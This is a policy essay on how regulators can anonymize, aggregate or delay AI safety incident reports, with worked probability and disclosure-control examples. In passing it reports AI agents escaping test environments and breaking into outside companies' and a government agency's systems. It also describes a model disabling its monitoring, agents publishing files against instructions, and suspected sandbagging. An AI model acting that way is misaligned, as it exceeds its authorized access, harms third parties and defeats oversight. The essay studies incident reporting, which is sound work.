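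Other names in the story came out soon after OpenAI's. In its notice, Hugging Face described the AI models that had refused to help it analyze the attack only as commercial frontier models. Within about a week, Tom's Hardware identified them as Anthropic's Fable 5 and an earlier Opus model. OpenAI did not name the maker of a software product that its agents had exploited on their way out, but by July 28 the company had been publicly identified as JFrog, according to Willison (2026), in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*. A published account mentioned a "third-party provider" whose systems the agents had also entered. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, reported on July 29 that Reuters had identified the provider as Modal Labs and Fortune had confirmed this.

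People who already knew the names published them or passed them on, and inference from the text seems to have played little part. JFrog published a note about working with OpenAI, and Willison links to JFrog's release notes, which credit OpenAI with finding eight security flaws. Software makers routinely credit whoever reports a flaw, so an incident report that mentions a newly discovered flaw in a commercial product may lead readers to a page that names the developer, and the body that publishes the anonymized report has no control over that page.

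Two accounts of one event can be hard to match. The Record noted that OpenAI and Hugging Face gave materially different descriptions of how the agents got in. A reader with an unsigned report from the developer and a signed notice from the victim might have thought they described separate incidents, at least until he compared the dates.

### Three developers and one evaluator

A second group of incidents is a harder test of anonymity because several developers had nearly the same accident. Anthropic, Meta and Google each had a model leave a test it was supposed to stay inside and enter real companies' systems. The tests all involved Irregular, a firm that evaluates the security risks of AI models.

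A nameless version might read: "During a security test involving an outside evaluator, a frontier developer's model entered the systems of real companies." On its own, this sentence could describe any of the five best-known developers. A reader who has followed the news will think of Anthropic, Meta and Google, which leaves 1.6 bits of uncertainty about which one it was. It would be hard to reveal less and still write a useful sentence about the event.

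Now suppose the report names Irregular as the evaluator. That confirms the reader's list of three, though another of Irregular's clients may have had an unannounced incident. Suppose the report also mentions, when explaining who else could have been at risk, that the same model answers users on the developer's own large social network. Of the five developers, only Meta and xAI fit that description, and only Meta is also on the list of three.

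A single added detail would be enough to identify Google. If the report mentions that the model also writes summaries for the developer's search engine, no other company on the list of three fits.

A report that omits Anthropic's name could still identify the company by describing how it found the incident. Callahan (2026) writes in *OpenAI’s Models Cheated Their Own Benchmark by Breaking Into Hugging Face* that the Hugging Face attack led Anthropic to review its own evaluations. If the report mentions that the developer discovered the event while reviewing old tests in the summer of 2026, a reader who remembers Anthropic's review, and knows of none at Meta or Google, will conclude that the developer is Anthropic. The number of victims could also identify the company. Anthropic said at the end of July that its models had breached three organizations, as Anadolu Agency reported, so a report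 that gave the number as three would match a published figure.

None of these details looks like a secret. An official checking the report for confidential material might remove the model's design but keep the sentence about the search engine, because everybody knows that Google has one. The official has to consider what each detail reveals when combined with the others, with what readers already know, and with what a company or its victim may publish later.

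Removing more details makes the developer harder to identify but the report less useful. If the report omits the evaluator, the product, the date, the number of victims and how the developer found the problem, readers learn only that a model got out of a test. A competitor's engineers would want to know which part of the test setup failed and how long the failure went unnoticed, but other people involved in the test would recognize those facts.

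### A larger industry, weak proof and wrong guesses

The industry may well be larger than five companies, since Chinese laboratories also build strong models. The Hugging Face case shows how much a large group of candidates can help preserve anonymity.

But the number of companies has to grow a lot to offset a single good clue. With 20 developers instead of five, the two clues in the earlier example point to company A with a probability of 44% instead of 79%. One more independent clue, five times as likely if the developer is A as if it is another company, brings the probability back to 80%. Quadrupling the number of developers therefore offsets slightly less than one such clue, and a full incident report may contain half a dozen.

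The number of companies publicly known to be covered by SB 53 has also been below five. As of January 26, 2026, LawAI counted only two publicly known frontier developers under the law's definition, xAI and OpenAI, and only one large frontier developer, OpenAI. Other companies may have qualified without saying so. Still, a journalist who obtained an unsigned risk summary then, of the kind that only large developers must file, would have had one confirmed candidate for its source.

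Even at 79%, suspicion is not proof, so the company can still deny the report or decline to comment. No court would hold it liable because of its share of the industry and a remark about outside testers. Removing the name therefore gives some protection to a company that mainly fears losing a lawsuit over a report.

Other readers need much less than proof. A journalist can call five press offices in an afternoon. A prosecutor can use a guess to decide whom to subpoena, and a hospital comparing two suppliers of AI agents can choose the one it doesn't suspect without explaining why. A competitor with a good guess about whose safeguards failed may be able to use it in a sales meeting. How much removing its name protects a company depends on which of these readers it is worried about.

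This uncertainty can also hurt the company's competitors. Readers who are right 79% of the time blame an innocent company in about one case out of five. After the first clue alone, when the probability that it was company A is 43%, a reader who accuses A is more likely to be wrong than right.

Readers may also wrongly suspect the companies that publish most. In the invented case of the coding model that switched off its monitor, a reader looking for a match would soon find OpenAI's October announcement that agents inside the company had been able to disable monitoring. If another developer had filed the report and had never published anything similar, readers would still suspect OpenAI. A wrong guess could also do more serious harm than losing a company a customer. In the Hugging Face case, the one well-documented wrong guess pointed at two nuclear powers.

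A company that did not file the report can say so, but each believable denial removes a candidate. The probability that Company A filed it, 79% after two clues, rises to 88% once two of the other four companies have denied filing, to 94% after a third denial, and to 100% after the fourth. Company A might 
falsely deny filing, but LawAI notes that SB 53 forbids large developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks from their models or how they manage them, and a lie about an incident could break that rule. A cautious lawyer would tell the company to say nothing, but once the others have denied filing, its silence would also be a clue.

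Developers could agree in advance never to confirm or deny a report, but such an agreement probably wouldn't hold. A company that was wrongly suspected would want to break it as soon as a large customer asked about the report.

### When the reporter is an employee

An employee who reports a problem hides in a smaller group than the employer does. Suppose a hypothetical developer has 2,000 employees. If any of them could have written the report, the company needs 11 bits of information to identify the author. If the report concerns a document that only 40 people have opened, the company needs 5.3 bits. If it describes something that a team of five found, the company needs 2.3 bits, the same as an outsider needs to identify the developer among five companies.

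The employer also has much better clues than an outsider. The most revealing clue is usually the content of the report. An engineer may describe an early version of a chart that her manager later corrected, or repeat an objection that somebody raised in a meeting of four people. She may not realize how few people know these details, because everyone she works with knows them.

Writing style is another clue to who wrote a report. People have habits of punctuation, spelling, word choice and sentence length, and an employer can compare an unsigned report with years of messages and documents from every member of the team. The comparison may not identify the author with certainty, but in a group of five it doesn't have to. A resemblance that makes one person three times as likely as each of the others to be the author raises her probability from 20% to 43%, the same increase as for company A.

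An employee who reports an incident can disguise her writing style by having a language model rewrite the report, but if she uses her employer's model on her work computer, the company may keep a record of the request. A careful employee would write on a private device and keep the text short and plain, though a short report leaves out some of the detail that would make investigators believe her.

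Access records are harder to avoid. For ordinary security reasons, companies log who opens files, searches databases and enters buildings. If the report quotes a figure from an internal test, the company can list everyone who viewed the results before the report arrived. Being on that list doesn't prove that a safety researcher sent the report, because her job is to look at test results. But if she was the only person who opened the file twice that week, her manager will probably want to question her about it.

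The people who notice an incident may also work for an outside evaluator. Very few of its staff will have taken part in any one test, and the evaluator depends on developers for its business. LawAI points out that SB 53 does not protect evaluation providers from retaliation for making reports or helping a government investigation.

### California's anonymous internal channel

To protect employees, SB 53 requires every large frontier developer to set up a reasonable process for covered employees to report anonymously to the company. Employees may use it if they believe in good faith that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken the law's transparency rules. The company must give the reporting employee monthly updates and tell its board every quarter about the reports and its responses.

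LawAI sees advantages in this. The company can fix a problem quickly without bringing in outsiders, the board learns what employees are worried about, and an employee who gets an unsatisfactory answer can still go to the authorities.

LawAI expects, though, that companies will often be able to work out who wrote an anonymous report, and notes that the law does not explicitly stop them from trying. The monthly updates are also difficult, because the company must reach a person whose name it is not supposed to know. A well-built system can send the updates to a numbered mailbox, but an employee who checks it from her office computer leaves another access record that could help identify her.

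Much depends on how many people may use the channel. The law guarantees it only to covered employees, and LawAI finds the definition of that group unclear, so a court may have to decide who qualifies. The definition could include anyone who works on information security, since theft of a model's weights can be a critical safety incident, or it could include only the few people on the safety team who deal with catastrophic risk.

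The broad reading protects reporters better because more people could be the source. The company starts with 8.6 bits of uncertainty about who reported if 400 employees may use the channel, but only 3.6 bits if 12 may. California's general whistleblower law already protects any employee who reports a violation to a colleague with the authority to investigate it. LawAI therefore thinks that all employees can most likely use the channel to report violations, but it is not yet clear whether companies will let them. Opening the channel to all staff would make reporters on the safety team somewhat harder to identify, but the company would have to read more reports that lead nowhere.

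An employee whose anonymity fails may also lack protection from retaliation. She needs only good faith to use the channel, but to claim that protection under SB 53 she needs "reasonable cause to believe" that there is a violation or a substantial danger. An engineer might honestly suspect that a model is hiding its abilities but have only two odd test results as evidence. She may report this anonymously, but if the company identifies and demotes her, and a court finds her evidence too thin, she has no claim under that part of the law, even though she used the channel as the legislature intended.

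The law also does not specify who runs the reporting channel. LawAI warns that a company could give the job to its own lawyers, whose duty is to the company, or to an executive whom an employee might accuse. SB 53 does not require a confidentiality policy either, so an employee has to trust whoever reads her report and may not know who that is.

Reporting outside the company is not clearly safer. According to LawAI, the law does not require anonymity or confidentiality when an employee reports to the Attorney General or the Office of Emergency Services. The Office's website offers to take reports confidentially, so in practice the Office may protect her better than the law requires. Going to the press is riskier, because SB 53 does not explicitly protect public disclosure even when the danger is imminent.

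Punishing retaliation after the fact gives employers only a modest reason to avoid it. The fine is at most $10,000 per violation, which is less than 0.002% of a large frontier developer's yearly revenue. An employee can also sue for damages, and the law makes that easier by shifting the burden of proof to the employer. LawAI thinks such lawsuits could deter retaliation where the fine would not.

A company can improve its employees' anonymity without any change in the law by telling more of them about its incidents. LawAI notes that SB 53 already gives companies a reason to do this, because employees who know that their company has reported an incident to the state are less likely to report it to the Attorney General themselves. If 300 people know about an incident instead of five, a report to a regulator could have been written by any of the 300.

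## Aggregation: publishing totals instead of individual reports

Even a carefully edited incident report can contain clues to which company filed it, so a government body may prefer to publish only totals that cover several reports. A total leaves out identifying details such as the test partner or product feature involved. But each company knows its own contribution, so if only a few companies contributed, one of them may be able to work out another's figure by subtracting its own from the total.

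### California's annual report

From January 1, 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must produce a yearly report with "anonymized and aggregated information" about the critical safety incidents it has reviewed since the previous report. According to the text of SB 53 on Counsel Stack, a legal research site, the Office must leave out anything that federal or state law forbids it to disclose, and anything that would compromise a developer's trade secrets or cybersecurity, public safety or national security.

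The report goes to the Legislature and the Governor. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) lists an amendment that directed the Attorney General to "publish" such a summary, but the final law requires the Office only to "produce" one. The public will probably still be able to read it, because the state's online register of agency reports, the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, has a column for a link to each year's edition.

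The law's section on the annual report does not define "anonymized" or "aggregated". It sets no minimum number of companies for a total and does not specify whether the Office should break the total down by type of incident. In May 2026, Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page explained how to submit reports but not how the Office would combine them. In November, *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out the law, still listed the triage of incident information among California's design choices. The Office appears not to have announced a method for combining reports.

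New York and Illinois have similar rules. New York's requires an annual report of "anonymized and aggregated" information from January 1, 2028, with the same exclusions as California's (New York State Senate, *Reporting*). New York's office must also include any information it considers relevant to the safety of frontier models, so its report could be more descriptive than California's. The Illinois report starts in 2029, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

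Illinois, unlike California, will also publish a list of large frontier developers. From 2027, these developers must file a disclosure statement to operate in the state, and the list will name those that have filed. Anyone trying to trace a total back to individual companies could then look up which large developers might have contributed to it.

California's first total may be very small. Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the state did not think the attack on Hugging Face met SB 53's reporting threshold. The July 2025 version of the bill might have covered the attack because, unlike the final law, it counted a loss of control that damaged only property.

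Very small totals can be the most revealing. If the Office reports zero incidents, readers know every company's figure. If it reports one, the company that filed it knows none of its competitors filed anything.

The totals may grow if California expands its reporting requirement, as the governor's panel recommended in November. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reports that the governor had asked in September how to include "a range of loss-of-control incidents". But more incidents would not necessarily make the companies harder to identify, because the number of companies would stay the same.

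### How statistical offices protect small groups

National statistical offices have the same problem when they publish, say, the sales of an industry with only three firms. They usually test each figure before publishing it and withhold any that fail.

The simplest rule is to publish a total only if a minimum number of companies, often three, contributed to it. With only two, each could subtract its own figure and learn the other's exactly.

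Under a dominance rule, the office withholds a total if the largest contributor, or the largest few together, supplied more than a set share of it. For example, if one company accounts for 95% of an industry's sales, the industry total is a good estimate of that company's sales, even if many small firms make up the rest.

Under the p% rule, the office withholds a total if one contributor could use it to estimate another's figure to within p percent. The office only needs to check how well the second-largest contributor could estimate the largest, because no other contributor acting alone could get a smaller percentage error.

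If T is the total, x₁ the largest contribution and x₂ the second largest, the second-largest company subtracts its own figure and estimates the largest at T − x₂. This estimate is too high by T − x₁ − x₂, which is what all the smaller companies contributed together. The office therefore withholds the total if:

T − x₁ − x₂ < (p/100) × x₁

Suppose company A reports eight incidents to the state, company B three and company C one, and the state wants to publish the total of 12. B subtracts its own 3 and estimates that A had 9. The true figure is 8, so B is wrong by 1, or 12.5%. Whether the state may publish depends on which rule it has adopted:

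| Rule | The total of 12 | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| At least three contributors | Three companies contributed | Publish |
| No company above 75% | A supplied 67% | Publish |
| No two companies above 85% together | A and B supplied 92% | Withhold |
| 10% rule | B's error is 12.5% | Publish |
| 20% rule | B's error is 12.5% | Withhold |

Many offices keep their value of p secret, because a company that knows the rule can learn something from a total passing it. If B knew that the state applied a 10% rule, it could rule out 9 incidents for A and none for C, because the total would then have failed. B would know that A had at most 8 incidents, and the true figure is 8. B could draw the same conclusion if the state mentioned that three companies had filed reports, because C must then have had at least one.

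If every company reported ten times as many incidents, the result under the p% rule would be the same. With reports of 80, 30 and 10, B would estimate A's figure at 90 and would again be wrong by 12.5%. A wider duty to report would therefore not by itself make California's total safer to publish.

A's figure would be harder to estimate if the incidents were spread more evenly. If each of the three companies had reported four, the total would still be 12, but B would estimate A's figure at up to 8, twice the true number. Adding contributors would also help. If two more companies had each added one incident to the original 12, B's estimate would be 11, an error of 37.5%, and the total of 14 would pass every rule in the table. Aggregation can therefore work for an industry of five companies if enough of them have incidents to report.

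Statistical offices developed these rules mainly for figures such as sales, where a competitor might profit from a close estimate. With incidents, even a rough comparison may be damaging. B can subtract its own three incidents from the total of 12 and learn that A and C had nine between them, so at least one of them had five or more. B's sales staff could then truthfully tell a customer that a competitor had reported more incidents than B, even if B couldn't say which competitor.

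An office that can't publish a figure can combine it with another one, ask the exposed company for permission to publish it, or give a range. If California reported "10 to 19" incidents, B would know only that A and C had between 7 and 16 together. But readers couldn't tell whether incidents had increased from 11 to 18, which lawmakers would probably want to know.

### Comparing one total with another

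A total that passes these tests can still reveal a company's figure to readers who can compare it with other numbers. Suppose the Office breaks the 12 incidents down into SB 53's four categories. It reports seven cases of deception, one of catastrophic harm and none of stolen or altered model weights, but withholds the number of losses of control because only A reported any. Anyone can subtract 7 and 1 from 12 to get A's figure, 4. Statistical offices generally have to withhold at least one other figure in the same table to protect a withheld one.

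Readers can do the same kind of subtraction with totals from successive years. If the total rises from 12 to 19 in the year after a new company trains its first frontier model, readers may guess that the newcomer reported seven incidents. That guess could be wrong, because the established companies may also have reported more. But each established company knows how much its own figure changed and can adjust its guess for that change.

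Once New York and Illinois start reporting, readers could also compare state totals. If one state counts 12 incidents and another counts 11 for the same period, someone will ask which developer had to file in only one of them. But different deadlines and review dates might also explain the gap, so this comparison would often mislead.

Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*, another law firm's summary, says the state's Attorney General must also publish annual summaries of whistleblower reports, starting in 2027. If the Attorney General's summary included an employee's report about a deceptive model and the Office's report listed no deception, readers would suspect that a company had failed to file. The company concerned would also know that one of its employees had gone to the state.

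Sometimes readers already know one company's figure from elsewhere. California's lawsuit, for example, gave a figure of more than 80 losses of control at OpenAI. If a state report had given a total of 100 such incidents for the same period, anyone could have worked out that the other developers had fewer than 20 between them. The subtraction would be valid only if the state and OpenAI had counted the same things.

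A summary can also expose companies without any arithmetic if the same thing is true of every contributor. Suppose the Office writes that five developers reported incidents and that in each case a model had disabled its monitoring. A reader who knows which five companies filed then knows what happened at all of them, even without being able to match a particular report to a company. If some of the incidents had been of another kind, the reader would not know which kind had happened at which company.

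### Planted reports

A competitor could also try to influence the total. Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) drew on 23 experts for *Beyond Predictable Paths*, a paper on how companies should report attacks on AI agents. They warn that someone who knows the rules for releasing totals could submit carefully written reports and combine them with the published figures to infer details of a competitor's incident. Security researchers call this a Sybil attack, in which one party poses as several.

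A competitor can use false reports to get around a minimum count meant to protect a lone reporter. Suppose the Office publishes a category only if it contains at least three reports, and a competitor wants to know whether anyone has reported a theft of model weights. The competitor submits two false reports of such thefts under different names. If the category then appears with a total of three, there was one genuine report. If it doesn't appear, there was none.

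This is somewhat possible in California because the Office also takes reports from the public. But the annual report covers only incidents that the Office has reviewed, so a false report would have to get past an official who could call the developer it named. The Office could also require a minimum number of companies rather than reports, because an outsider can easily invent three members of the public but would find it hard to pose as three frontier model companies.

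The industry's small size helps here, because the Office can get to know every company that has to file. A voluntary exchange that accepts anonymous submissions would have more trouble, since it could not tell whether three reports came from three companies or one.

Pustozerova and colleagues also describe an attack that checking would not catch, because the resulting report would be true. An attacker could break into a system whose operator has to report such incidents, solely to make the operator disclose confidential information. The researchers see publishing only aggregates as one way to limit what the attacker could learn, although it does not solve the problem of planted reports.

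### A former antitrust benchmark

US antitrust enforcers once gave specific numbers for how many companies a published statistic should cover. In 1996, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission issued policy statements on health care that included a "safety zone" for hospitals and other providers that exchanged information about prices and wages. Except in extraordinary circumstances, the agencies would not challenge an exchange that met these conditions:

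- A third party, such as a trade association or university, managed the survey.
- The data were more than three months old.
- At least five providers contributed to each published statistic.
- No provider accounted for more than 25% of a statistic, by weight.
- Recipients could not identify any particular provider's prices or wages.

The agencies set their numbers to keep competing hospitals from using shared data to coordinate prices or hold down pay, not to encourage accident reporting. The numbers are still a useful benchmark because they were meant to limit how much competitors in a concentrated market could learn about each other.

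The three AI companies in the example fall well short of this standard. There are too few contributors, and A's eight incidents make up 67% of the total. To bring A's share down to 25%, the other companies would need at least 24 incidents between them instead of four. An incident that reached the Office in December would also be too recent to include in a January report.

Five frontier developers could meet the benchmark only if all five had incidents to report. If one went a year without incidents, the state could not publish that year's total, even if the other four had eight incidents each.

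The safety zone no longer exists, because the Justice Department withdrew the statements in February 2023 and the Federal Trade Commission did the same in July. The day before the department acted, Doha Mekki, a senior Justice Department official, said that pricing algorithms and machine learning could make even old data valuable to competitors. The agencies did not replace the numerical thresholds, so companies that exchange information must now rely on general antitrust law. Under that law, a court considers how concentrated the market is, what kind of information the companies share and how the exchange affects competition.

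A group of AI developers therefore couldn't protect itself legally by finding a fifth member and waiting three months. The agencies came to consider those conditions too lenient, which is a reason for caution about any total that doesn't meet even them. The legal risk is probably greater for a voluntary exchange among developers than for reports that a state requires, because companies that file with a state aren't sharing information directly with each other.

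### Adding random noise

Differential privacy, which Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced in 2006, lets a publisher release a total without guessing what readers already know. The publisher must add a random number to the true total, large enough that the published result would have been almost as likely if any one contributor's data had been missing.

A parameter called epsilon (ε) sets how strict this is. For every possible result, the probability of publishing it with a contributor's data must be at most e^ε times the probability without that data, and the reverse must also hold. With ε = 1, the factor is about 2.7, so a reader who saw a 50% chance that company A had reported any incidents could raise that estimate to at most 73% after seeing the total. This limit holds whatever else the reader knows, so it still applies if company B subtracts its own figure from the total.

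How much noise differential privacy requires depends on what counts as one contributor. The US Census Bureau used it for the 2020 census, where each contributor was one person among more than 330 million, so hiding one person had little effect on a national total. To hide a frontier developer, a state has to hide everything the company reported.

Suppose one company can contribute at most eight incidents. The standard method draws the noise from a Laplace distribution, which peaks sharply at zero and falls away on both sides. Its scale is the largest possible contribution divided by ε, so with ε = 1 the scale is 8. The standard deviation is √2 times the scale, or about 11.3, which is almost as large as the true total of 12.

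Noise of that size makes the total almost useless. The published figure would fall between −12 and 36 about 95% of the time, and it would be negative about 11% of the time. The Office could round negative figures up to zero, but readers still couldn't tell a quiet year from a bad one. If the true total doubled from 12 to 24 the next year, the increase would be smaller than the typical error in comparing the two years, about 16.

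The Office could use much less noise if it tried to hide only a single incident. The standard deviation would then be 1.4, and the published total would usually be within two or three of the true one. But the guarantee weakens with each additional incident a company reports, so the company with the most reports would be the least protected. For A, with eight incidents, the factor of 2.7 becomes e^8, or nearly 3,000, which offers almost no protection.

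The Office has to set the maximum without looking at the reports, because a maximum that depended on the true figures would reveal something about them. If the maximum is eight incidents per company and one company has 80, the total will be far too low. If the maximum is 80, the standard deviation rises to about 113.

The method would work with many more companies. If they reported four incidents each on average, as in the example, and none could contribute more than eight, about 57 companies would bring the standard deviation down to 5% of the total. Even then, the protection would weaken with each annual report, because readers would get another noisy measurement of the same companies. After five reports with ε = 1, the overall limit on what readers can learn about a company's whole record is a factor of e^5, or about 148.

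### Adding figures without revealing them

Secure multi-party computation is a family of cryptographic methods that let several parties calculate a joint result while each keeps its own figures secret. It protects contributors from whoever adds up the figures, whereas differential privacy protects them from the readers of the total.

A simple version works with random pieces. Each company splits its figure into three numbers between 0 and 99 that look random by themselves but whose sum ends in the right two digits. Company A, with eight incidents, might choose 37, 92 and 79, which add up to 208. It keeps one number and sends one to each of the other companies. B and C do the same with their own figures:

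| | Piece held by A | Piece held by B | Piece held by C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's 8 incidents | 37 | 92 | 79 |
| B's 3 incidents | 64 | 15 | 24 |
| C's 1 incident | 50 | 88 | 63 |
| Last two digits of the sum | 51 | 95 | 66 |

Each company adds up the pieces it holds and announces the last two digits of the sum. The three announced numbers, 51, 95 and 66, add up to 212, and the last two digits, 12, are the correct total. During the calculation, B saw only one of A's three pieces, and that piece could equally well have belonged to any figure from 0 to 99.

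Researchers at MIT built a system of this kind for cybersecurity losses, which companies are also reluctant to disclose. De Castro, Lo, Reynolds and colleagues described the system, SCRAM (Secure Cyber Risk Aggregation and Measurement), in 2020. Each company encrypts its data before sending them to a central computer, which can do the calculation without decrypting them. No company can decrypt anything alone, so they have to work together to decrypt the result.

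Six large companies took part in the pilot and learned how widely the group had adopted 171 security measures. They also pooled data on their losses from 49 security incidents and linked the losses to the measures that had failed. The costliest failures included weak defenses against malware, communication over unauthorized network ports and poor management of security logs. No company had to show its own losses to the others or to MIT.

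That result is more useful than a count of incidents because it shows a company where to spend money. Frontier developers could use the same method to calculate which of their safeguards failed most often. The pilot had six companies, about as many as would take part among frontier developers, but those six had volunteered. It is unclear whether rival AI companies would join while prosecutors are asking about their incidents.

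The cryptography does not prevent companies from inferring each other's figures from the result. If the total is 12, B can subtract its own 3 and estimate A's figure at 9. The companies could program the system to release a total only if it passed a 20% rule. In this example it would release nothing, and B, knowing that its own figure was small, would suspect that one of the others had reported most of the incidents.

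The companies could also program the system to add noise to the total before anyone saw it, but with so few participants the noise would again have to be large.

California has little use for secure computation, because its Office of Emergency Services already receives the individual reports. The Office can also question a company about a figure that looks wrong, whereas in a secure computation a company could enter two incidents instead of eight and nobody would notice. The method is better suited to a voluntary exchange among companies that want to compare their records but don't trust anyone to collect them.

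### Causes and sequences

A public body can make totals more informative by dividing them into categories, but each division leaves fewer reports in a category. Dividing SB 53's four kinds of incident by whether they involved internal use of a model gives eight categories. Twelve incidents would average 1.5 per category. If the Office required three contributors for each published figure, it would probably have to withhold most of the table.

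Pustozerova and colleagues recommend that standardized reports avoid narrative text and use categories broad enough for each to contain a sufficient number of reports. Narrow categories can identify a company, or their counts can be lost when the publisher adds noise or withholds small figures. They acknowledge that broad categories may combine incidents that have little in common.

In the invented example of the coding model that switched off its monitor, the annual report would show one more case of deception and perhaps one more incident involving internal use. It would leave out the details an engineer at another developer would want to know: why the model had permission to change the monitoring software at all, how it concealed the change, and what gave it away.

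Totals leave out details that can change which lesson a company should draw. IBTimes UK describes an episode from September 20 in which, the state alleges in its complaint against OpenAI, an agent escaped from its test environment during a training run and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI detected this within minutes, but there was no automatic stop, and the run continued for another two hours until human reviewers stepped in. In a table, this would appear only as one loss of control, and a reader might wrongly conclude that developers need better detection.

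The order of events also matters. According to Hugging Face's reconstruction of the attack on it, the agent got out of OpenAI's test environment and into an outside system that it used as a base. It then exploited two flaws in the software Hugging Face uses to process datasets. One exposed files containing passwords and other credentials, and the other let the agent run its own code. A table could list an escape, a data exposure and an unauthorized use of code, but a developer that wanted to prevent a similar attack would need to know how each step made the next one possible.

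Some incidents involving AI agents may have no faulty component, so a table that sorted incidents by faulty component would leave them out. Pustozerova and colleagues point out that an agent's incident can develop over many steps of reasoning, tool use and access to stored memory. Each model and program involved may work as its makers intended, and the failure may come only from the way they interact.

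## Delay: publishing later

A government body can preserve the sequence of events in an incident, which totals leave out, by publishing the full account some months later. The delay reduces what a company loses if readers recognize it, but does much less to stop them from recognizing it.

### What changes while a report waits

Delaying publication gives engineers time to repair the flaw that a report describes. Until they do, an account of how an AI agent got into someone's computers can show other intruders how to do the same. The developer may also retire the model in the meantime, so customers who read about its failures will no longer be using it, though they may wonder about its successor. Journalists and competitors' sales teams usually care less about an old failure than a new one. The former antitrust safety zone for hospitals relied on a similar idea when it required data to be more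 than three months old.

Publishing later does not by itself add companies to the anonymity set. If five developers could have had an incident in June 2026, the same five are candidates when the report comes out in June 2027, even if new developers have appeared since. A new developer becomes a candidate only if the report omits the incident's date and describes something that developer might also have done.

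While a report is delayed, readers get more material to compare it with. Earlier in 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents hijacked a German wiki site, and OpenAI did not disclose it. According to Nolan (2026) in *Fortune*, the company confirmed the incident only after Reuters published a story with comments from unnamed employees. Outside researchers also find evidence. Transluce, an independent AI research lab, traced agents that seemed to come from OpenAI to a failed attack on the US Department of Education's website, though it could not attribute everything it found to OpenAI, according to Mediafax's *Imagini ale utilizatorilor ChatGPT au ajuns în afara platformei*. Court filings can add clues too, as California's complaint did with its figure of more than 80 losses of control.

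Developers themselves publish some of the later clues about which company a report describes. OpenAI has said it used to include some misalignment cases in the system cards of new models, according to ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*. An official who edits an anonymized report in June cannot check it against a system card published in October.

### Fixed waits, batches and triggers

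The simplest schedule is a fixed waiting period, but by itself it hides very little. If a public body releases every report exactly 180 days after receiving it, a reader who sees one released on December 15 knows the company filed it on June 18. A random wait of three to nine months would hide the date better.

Releasing reports in batches hides their dates without any randomness. If the body removes the dates and releases all the reports from a six-month period on the same day, readers know only that it received each report sometime in that period. Most of the large developers will probably have tested a new model in that time, so the period doesn't identify any one of them. Batching also weakens clues from product features, because a feature that only one company offered in January may be common by June. It doesn't disguise an unusual safety test or a victim who has spoken publicly.

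Publishing reports in batches makes some wait much longer than others. OpenAI published six misalignment incidents together on September 16. It had discovered one on August 9, another on July 9 and at least two on May 25, according to Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception*, so those reports waited between 38 and 114 days. OpenAI could give the dates because it published under its own name, but an anonymous batch that included them would lose most of the benefit of batching.

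The body could also wait to publish until after an event, such as a repair or the model's retirement. Software security already works roughly this way. Under OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025), which covers flaws it finds in other companies' software, OpenAI tells the maker privately and usually publishes only with the maker's consent. OpenAI sets no strict timetable but may publish without consent if attackers are already using the flaw or the maker fails to act.

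Delaying publication until the fault is repaired is safest for everyone who runs the system, but the timing can reveal the source. If reports are published when the model retires, a reader can look up which developer retired one that week. The developer also controls the retirement date and could postpone publication for years by keeping the model in service. Publishing in the first batch after the repair, with a fixed deadline, would reduce both problems.

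| Schedule | What it blurs | What readers can still use |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed wait | The link to current news | The filing date, by subtraction |
| Batch | The date, the order of incidents, features that have since spread | Test design, evaluator, scale, victim |
| Release on an event | The filing date, since repairs take varying amounts of time | Public news of the repair or retirement |

### What a lesson is worth after a year

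AI developers replace their best models quickly. Epoch AI found that between February 2024 and June 2026, models stayed at the top of its capability index for a median of about seven weeks. If every model lasted that long, the top model would change three or four times during a six-month delay and about seven times during a one-year delay.

Lessons go out of date more slowly than those changes suggest, because customers keep using older models and developers can reuse the same testing software for new ones. How long a lesson lasts depends on what went wrong. A warning about a software flaw is most useful in the first days and has very little use once everyone has installed the fix. A report about one model's odd behavior may lose much of its value when the developer trains a successor differently. Mistakes in an agent's permissions can outlast several models, and organizational mistakes,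 such as having no automatic stop, can last even longer.

Two incidents that OpenAI published in September suggest that such a lesson can stay useful for at least half a year. In October 2025, a model that could not find a source for its answer uploaded a file to a temporary hosting service and tried to cite it, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*. In April 2026, agents told to use only local files had trouble sharing them, and one put the files on the public internet and sent the others a link. A warning about the October upload would still have been useful in April, but Financial Express gives May 25 as the discovery date for what appears to be the October case, so OpenAI could not have warned anyone in time.

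How useful a delayed report is also depends on how far behind the reader is. OpenAI argues that other developers may meet the same problems as their systems reach similar capabilities. A report delayed by a year would come too late for a rival two months behind, but a developer two years behind could still use it.

That argument for speed led OpenAI to stop holding reports for batches and system cards. Under its new rules, it aims to publish simple cases within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within 12, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*. Complex cases have no deadline. The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026) notes that the Hugging Face attack would have been a complex case, so the incidents that matter most to outsiders may still take the longest to be published.

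### The Medicare breach

In June 2026, an experimental OpenAI model was researching public spending on medicines for skin conditions. It broke into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance, and opened non-public files. On November 23, the government released to parliament nearly 100 pages of emails and text messages that show what happened next. The dates below come from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* and are in Australian time. In California time, the breach happened on June 18.

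| Date | What happened | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| June 19 | The agent gets into the portal | 0 |
| August 12 | By now, OpenAI's security team has recorded the breach | 54 |
| September 10 | OpenAI emails an inbox meant for security tips from the public | 83 |
| September 11 | Services Australia's staff find the email in a daily check | 84 |
| September 15 | The agency confirms the flaw and takes the portal offline | 88 |
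| September 19 | The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learn of the breach | 92 |

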